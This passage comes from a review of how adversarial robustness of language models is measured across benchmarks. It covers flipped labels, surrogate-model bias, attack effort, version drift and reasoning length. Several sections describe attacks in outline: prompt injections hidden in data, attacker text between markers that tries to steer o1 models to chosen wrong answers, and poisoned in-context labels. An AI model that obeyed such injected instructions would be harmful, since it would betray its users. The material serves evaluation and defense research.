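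Model family mattered more than head dimension in these results. Among models with a head dimension of 128, tolerance ranged from 20% to 60%. The smallest Qwen model, with a head dimension of 64, tolerated more flipped labels than any Cerebras-GPT or Pythia model in the table. Training data is a likely reason, since Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text than Pythia. To isolate the effect of head dimension, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on the same text.

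### Qwen2.5 with and without instruction tuning

Zhang claims that instruction tuning helps small models reach the necessary accuracy but does not cause the trend with size. The evidence comes from three pairs of Qwen2.5 models, tested with four examples.

| Parameters | Base: clean accuracy | Base: tolerance | Instruct: clean accuracy | Instruct: tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 0% | 84% | 37% |
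| 1.5 billion | 100% | 53% | 97% | 40% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The first part of the claim rests on only one pair of models, in which the smallest base model was not much better than guessing but its tuned version could do the task. The second part is reasonable within limits, because tolerance rises with size in both columns.

Tuning may still make a difference above the cut-off. Zhang describes the larger base and tuned models as nearly identical, but at 1.5 billion parameters the tuned model's tolerance was 13 points lower. The tie at 60% for the 3-billion-parameter models may be a ceiling. The smallest model also reached 60% on film reviews, and the paper mentions ceiling effects in its measurements.

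### Do larger models follow flipped labels?

Earlier work by Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models are more easily swayed by flipped labels. They gave models 16 examples per label, flipped a growing share of the labels, up to 100%, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so with all the labels flipped it mostly gave the reversed answer. The accuracy of small models changed little and seldom fell below chance.

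The Llama models that Shi and colleagues tested, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, behaved similarly. In both base and chat versions, the larger models were more accurate with correct examples but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose.

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions called Flan-PaLM and found that tuning reduced the effect of wrong labels. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of base PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM never did worse than guessing. But when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the tuned models learned them better. Tuning seems to have made the models better at learning from examples and more reliant on the ordinary meanings of words.

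Newer small models partly follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SST-2 with eight examples. It scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with all of them flipped, so it followed the flipped labels about half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn a reversed meaning, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. However, that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do.

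### Skill in one test, failure in another

Jerry Wei and colleagues treat text-davinci-002's low accuracy as evidence of an ability, because the model learned a new rule from the prompt and applied it instead of its prior knowledge. In Zhang's test, the same behaviour would count as a failure. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) goes further than Wei's team and scores answers against the flipped labels, so following them raises a model's score. It reports that all its models, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn the flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text.

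The right scoring depends on what the examples are for. A company that searches reviews for complaints may label every complaint "positive", meaning that the search found something, and it needs a model that follows its examples. If an attacker has inserted the same labels into a collection of examples, the prompt can be identical, but the company needs a model that ignores those labels.

The share of flipped labels also matters. If every label is reversed, the examples form a consistent rule that a reasonable person might adopt, but if only one in four is wrong, following the majority of examples leads to the same correct answer as relying on prior knowledge. A model could therefore answer correctly despite a few wrong labels and still adopt a complete reversal. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) found that, in a synthetic task, a transformer could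 memorise the labels in its prompt, including the 20% that were wrong, and still answer every new question correctly.

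## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be ranked together

The ChatGPT study lists an "attack success rate" of 39.9% for ChatGPT on SST-2, and Yang and colleagues list one of 18.5% for the largest OPT model on the same dataset. The two rates almost certainly measure different things, so a single ranking that showed OPT as more than twice as robust would be misleading. ChatGPT's figure is almost certainly its error rate on 148 items, most of them designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and ChatGPT worked from a prompt alone. OPT's figure is the share of its correct answers that a synonym attack overturned. That attack searched for word substitutions that would fool OPT itself, which Yang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the task.

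### The cases side by side

The table lists the main tests from the earlier sections. A dash means the test did not include the factor or could not separate it from other factors.

| Test | Altered text | Attack | Measure | Models | Effect of size | Effect of architecture | Effect of instruction or chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, FLAN and T0 on ANLI | Whole items, written by people | Static | Robust accuracy | Prompted | Unclear, most sizes at chance | – | Higher scores, perhaps from ordinary skill |
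| Encoders and T5 on AdvGLUE | Words, sentences, whole items | Static | Robust accuracy | Fine-tuned | No pattern | No clear effect | – |
| Turbal and colleagues | Synonyms | Adaptive | ASR | Fine-tuned | Slight gain after extra training | No clear effect | – |
| ChatGPT and nine others | AdvGLUE and ANLI items | Static | Error rate | Prompted | No pattern | – | OpenAI's tuned models led, others mixed |
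| Yang and colleagues | Synonyms | Adaptive | ASR | Fine-tuned | Gain on most tasks | Autoregressive models ahead on three of five tasks | Flan-T5 mostly easier to fool |
| Zhu and colleagues | Instructions | Mostly adaptive | Relative drop | Prompted | No pattern | – | Gain in one pair |
| Howe and colleagues | Added tokens | Adaptive | ASR | Fine-tuned | Gain on average, not on every task | – | – |
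| FLUKE | Single linguistic changes | Static | Share of changed results | Mostly prompted | Gain up to 70 billion parameters | Little difference | – |
| Skywork reward models | Edits, inserted sentences | Mostly adaptive | ASR | Trained to score answers | No consistent effect | – | – |
| Zhang | Labels of solved examples | Static | Tolerated share of wrong labels | Prompted | Gain, with exceptions | – | Gain only for the smallest pair |

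Tests that give conflicting results about size or tuning usually differ in several other columns too, so we can't determine from the table which difference is responsible. Even when the columns match, the scores may not be comparable. Turbal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both measured the attack success rate (ASR) of adaptive synonym attacks on fine-tuned models, yet GPT-2 looked far more vulnerable in one study than OPT models of similar size did in the other.

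### Attacks made against another model

A static benchmark favors models that are unlike the surrogate models used to build it. Suppose three models each misjudge 30 of the same 100 altered sentences, so they are equally robust on the full set. If a tester builds a benchmark from the 30 sentences that model A misjudges, A scores 0% on it. Model B, a close relative that shares 20 of A's errors, scores 33%. Model C, whose errors are unrelated to A's, would share about nine of them and score about 70%.

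In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in three open models of similar size. They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the word-replacement attack BAE. In each run, they searched for edits that fooled one model and then gave the edited questions to all three.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
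|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Edited against Mistral | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Edited against Qwen2 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Edited against Llama 3.1 | 53% | 69% | 53% |

Each model lost the most accuracy on the questions edited to fool it. Qwen2 would score 16 points higher than Llama on a benchmark designed to fool Llama, but eight points lower on one designed to fool Qwen2.

The same bias can look like an effect of size. Dubrovsky and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 models with 1, 3 and 11 billion parameters, always searching for edits against the largest model. The 11-billion model lost 17 points, the 3-billion model 8 and the 1-billion model 3. They conclude that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some changes. But when they left out the 11-billion model and made the edits against the 3-billion one, it also lost 17 points, so being the target explains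 these losses better than size does.

### AdvGLUE++ and the GPT models

AdvGLUE's surrogates were BERT and RoBERTa, so the benchmark should be easier for chatbots than for encoders of equal robustness. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvGLUE++, a version with chatbots as surrogates, and uses it to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues took ordinary items from GLUE's public development sets and ran five word-changing attacks against three open models: Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B, a version of Vicuna trained further on human preferences. These models write their labels as text and have no classification layer for the attacks to use, so the attacks searched for edits that changed the probability of each possible label given the prompt. They then gave the resulting texts to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

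The table shows average accuracy over six test sets, followed by the reported drop from accuracy on matching clean items.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Drop for GPT-3.5 (points) | Drop for GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 78.2% | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% | 29.9 | 32.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% | 19.4 | 24.3 |

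The best system on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard at the time scored 65.8% on adversarial items, 26.9 points below its clean score. Both GPT models looked far more robust by this measure. On AdvGLUE++, however, their scores dropped by 19 to 32 points, so their advantage may have depended largely on the choice of surrogate models. The leaderboard system was not tested on AdvGLUE++ and might have done better there than either GPT model.

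The new surrogates are unusually closely related to the models under test. Alpaca's developers tuned it on instruction data generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Both surrogates may have inherited some of the GPT models' weaknesses as well as their capabilities.

The two benchmarks also alter text in different ways. AdvGLUE includes rewritten sentences, distractions and human-written items as well as word changes, whereas AdvGLUE++ has only word changes. This difference cannot explain the lower scores on AdvGLUE++, because the gap remains when only word changes are compared. GPT-4's average error rate on word changes was 19.8% on AdvGLUE and between 35.5% and 46.8% on the three AdvGLUE++ sets.

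Faulty labels could explain part of the gap. Human annotators confirmed the labels of AdvGLUE's automatically altered examples, but the paper's main account of AdvGLUE++ includes no such check. The QQP scores are especially suspicious because GPT-4 got 92.2% right on AdvGLUE but only 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ set made against Alpaca, far below the 50% expected from guessing. As on MRPC, replacing a word in only one text of a pair can change the correct answer, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right and the stored label wrong.

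The ranking of the two GPT models also depends on the test set. GPT-4 led by ten points on AdvGLUE's QQP items, but GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on all three AdvGLUE++ QQP sets. On film reviews, both models scored higher on every AdvGLUE++ set than on AdvGLUE.

### How hard the attacker tries

Adaptive attacks avoid the problem of surrogates, but their results depend on how many attempts they make. If each attempt independently fools a model with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

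1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose one study attacks a model five times per input, with a 10% chance of success each time, and another attacks a different model 20 times per input, with a 5% chance each time. If the attempts were independent, the published attack success rates would be about 41% and 64%. The second model would look less robust, although each attempt is half as likely to succeed against it. Real attempts are not independent, because a search uses the results of failed attempts to choose later ones, but more attempts still raise the success rate.

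*Risk Under Pressure* argues that studies should also report how much computing power the attacker used. The paper is about refusals of harmful requests, but its argument applies equally to wrong answers. If a study allows ten attempts and reports only whether any succeeded, a model that fails on the first attempt gets the same score as one that fails only on the tenth. Counting attempts can mislead too, because one step of a gradient-guided search may require over a hundred runs of the model, while filling in a ready-made template requires only one.

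The paper therefore plots the success rate against the FLOPs used so far. The curve shows how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half the inputs. Unlike running time, the FLOP count does not depend on the hardware.

By this measure, the benefit of size varies greatly with the attack. To reach a 50% success rate, a gradient-guided search needed about 20 times as much computation against Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters as against the version with 0.5 billion. For a template attack, which uses much less computation, the ratio was only 2.8. After ten attempts, the gradient-guided search had succeeded on 99% of inputs for the small model and 73% for the large one, while the template attack had succeeded on 99% and 94%, respectively.

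Most of the twentyfold increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. A fair comparison needs both the amount of computation and the number of attempts. FLOPs also don't count human work, such as the hours spent writing the templates, so they are of little use for comparing an automatic attack with a human-written test like ANLI.

### Unusable and one-sided answers

Prompted models sometimes give answers outside the permitted options, and researchers usually count these as wrong. Wang and colleagues report that, with a prompt warning that someone might have altered the text, GPT-3.5 gave unusable answers to 2.6% of the clean items and 9.8% of the AdvGLUE items. It often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, as a human reader might sometimes do. GPT-4 seldom did this, but it sometimes called a review neutral when the only options were positive and negative.

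The scoring rule can change which prompt looks better. When unusable answers were counted as wrong, GPT-3.5 scored 64.1% on AdvGLUE with a prompt that included a warning and 67.4% with the simplest prompt. Excluding those answers would raise the scores to roughly 71% and 69%, so the warning would seem to help.

One-sided answers are harder to notice, because every answer is a valid label. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models as moderators that label posts as hateful or normal, then judge them again after seeing a rebuttal. On a dataset called SBIC, size appeared to harm robustness:

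| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one of the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 64.8% | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| 9 billion | 78.8% | 19.6% |

Under attack, however, the smallest model labelled 80.1% of the hateful posts correctly but only 5.0% of the normal ones. It labelled nearly everything hateful, and its higher average accuracy came from this bias. GPT-J and BLOOM may have had a similar bias on AdvGLUE. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would reveal such biases.

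### Changed labels and familiar test items

Attacks differ in how often they change the correct answer, so one attack may have a higher success rate only because it changes more answers. Dubrovsky and colleagues found BAE the most effective attack, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that for BAE and one other attack, people matched the original label little more than half the time. Those texts were film reviews, and the correct answers to exam questions may change less often. Even so, some of BAE's greater success compared with a typo attack may come from changed answers rather than weaknesses in the models.

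Models may also have seen the test items in training, and the effect on a score depends on which version they saw. If a model has memorised the clean items, its clean accuracy will be too high, and any alteration that disrupts its memory will look like a successful attack. AdvGLUE++ is exposed to this problem because its items come from public GLUE data. With public adversarial collections such as ANLI, a model may have trained on the adversarial items, which makes its robust accuracy too high.

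*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that ten safety classifiers were all 6 to 57 points less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. The comparison does not show whether this was because the classifiers had trained on the public prompts or because the new prompts were harder.

### One name for several versions

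Developers often update a commercial model without changing its name. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) compared dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its tests combined clean and adversarial items from GLUE and AdvGLUE with clean and altered instructions from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

The next table shows GPT-3.5's zero-shot accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences.

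| Version of GPT-3.5 | Clean instructions | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% |

The November version scored so far below chance on unaltered text that the result suggests unusable answers, not necessarily poor judgment of sentiment. Liu and colleagues looked at its replies and found that it often failed to follow the required format. Yet it was the best of the three at refusing harmful requests, and they suspect that new safety measures harmed its performance on other tasks. OpenAI has not published enough detail to test this.

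On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June version of the model to the January one, so anyone requesting the model by that name could have had it change in the middle of an experiment. Liu and colleagues, who were running weekly tests, saw clean accuracy fall that week on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI but rise on QQP. Accuracy on adversarial inputs also changed.

Newer versions of GPT-4 were not reliably more robust. With three solved examples in the prompt, the three earlier versions scored 84–87% on clean MNLI items, and the fourth, from April 2024, scored 69%. Altering the instruction changed each score by only a few points, so the versions differed mainly in their ordinary accuracy. A paper that names its model only as "GPT-4" could be reporting results for any of the four.

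### What a parameter count leaves out

The developers of many of the strongest commercial models do not publish parameter counts, so researchers cannot compare these models by size as they can the open Pythia models. In the FLUKE comparison, this was true of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some models also have two relevant sizes. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. Its total count includes every parameter it stores, while its active count includes only those it uses for one token. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones. The largest Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so Mistral Large 3 is about 1.7 times as large by total count but about a tenth as large by active count.

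Whether to measure model size by total or active parameters depends on the hypothesis. If larger models are more robust because they can store more rare spellings and synonyms, the total count is the natural measure. The computation an attacker needs depends mainly on the active count. A chart of robustness against "model size" that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models could show a trend under one count and none under the other.

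### The same model with more time to reason

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the amount of reasoning can vary while the weights stay the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to mislead.

In several of the tests, the model received an addition problem, a multiplication problem or a problem from the MATH dataset, along with an instruction to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote the text between the markers and tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. (The numbers to be added or multiplied have two digits according to the paper's text, but four according to its captions.) The attacker's text never changed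 the correct answer, so it was adversarial in the usual sense.

They used three main attacks:

- The first filled the space with many solved examples that all had the wrong kind of answer.
- The second had another language model write the text and revise it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.
- The third replaced the text with number vectors optimised directly against the model. Ordinary users cannot do this, since it requires access to the model's weights.

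The attack using solved examples succeeded more often with more text, but for any amount of text, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against the optimised vectors on nearly all tasks, although an attacker with enough vectors could still succeed at the longest reasoning times tested. Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

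There were exceptions. When the target was seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to work out the attacker's pattern. A different attack, which tried to make the models reason less, worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

The measure is also narrower than an ordinary ASR, because an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. If the solution to a problem was 50 and the attacker wanted 42, a wrong answer of 43 counted as a failed attack. These success rates would therefore look low beside those of Yang and colleagues or Howe and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success.

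#### Later replies

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" when a model stopped early. In one test, the model had to carry out an instruction and ignore a second, unrelated one hidden in the data. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the hidden instructions to ignoring about 75%. The model's size, architecture and training did not change, so someone comparing models with different reasoning limits could easily mistake such a gain for an effect of one of those factors.

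Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they scored the reasoning itself. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with none of the attacker's unwanted content in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Longer reasoning has more chances to include such content, which matters if an attacker can read the reasoning or if the model uses tools while reasoning. But a model can consider a wrong instruction and still reject it, so these figures do not mean that its final answers became less accurate.

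McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. They studied attacks on images, against which o1's robustness had improved much less. In one experiment, they told models to ignore any writing in a picture while an attacker adjusted the pixels. The instruction made a model with extensive adversarial training much harder to attack, made little difference to one with less of this training, and made an ordinary model easier to attack. Similarly, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until they trained its image-processing part on attacked pictures.

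They suggest that a model has to represent the attacked input reasonably well before it can reason about it. The same may be true of text, though these experiments do not test that. Extra reasoning might help a model work out a sentence containing a misspelt word, but only if it can still recognise the word.

### Checks before comparing two scores

Few pairs of scores from different papers pass all of the following checks, so a comparison within one study is usually more reliable.

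1. **Inputs.** Make sure that both models faced the same items from the same release and the same part of the dataset. AdvGLUE's development and test sets, for example, are different collections.
2. **Surrogates.** For a static benchmark, find out which models the attack searched against, and whether either model under comparison is related to them.
3. **Effort.** For an adaptive attack, compare the search method, the limits on changes to the text and the number of attempts. Compare the computation too if both papers report it.
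4. **Formula.** Work out what each percentage is a share of. Where the papers give counts, recalculate both scores in the same way.
5. **Ordinary skill.** Look for clean accuracy well above chance, preferably for each label separately.
6. **Unusable answers.** See how many there were and whether the researchers counted them as wrong.
7. **Correct labels.** Look for a human check of the altered texts. If people scored only 80% on them, a model's score of 80% is no sign of weakness.
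8. **Model and settings.** Note the exact version, the date of the test, the prompt, any fine-tuning and the limit on reasoning. For a mixture-of-experts model, note which parameter count the paper uses.
9. **Earlier exposure.** Compare the release date of the test items with the models' training dates, and look for results on new items.
10. **Chance.** Allow for the number of items. With 148 of them, two models that score around 50% can differ by 11 points through chance alone. With 1,000, the margin is still about four points.
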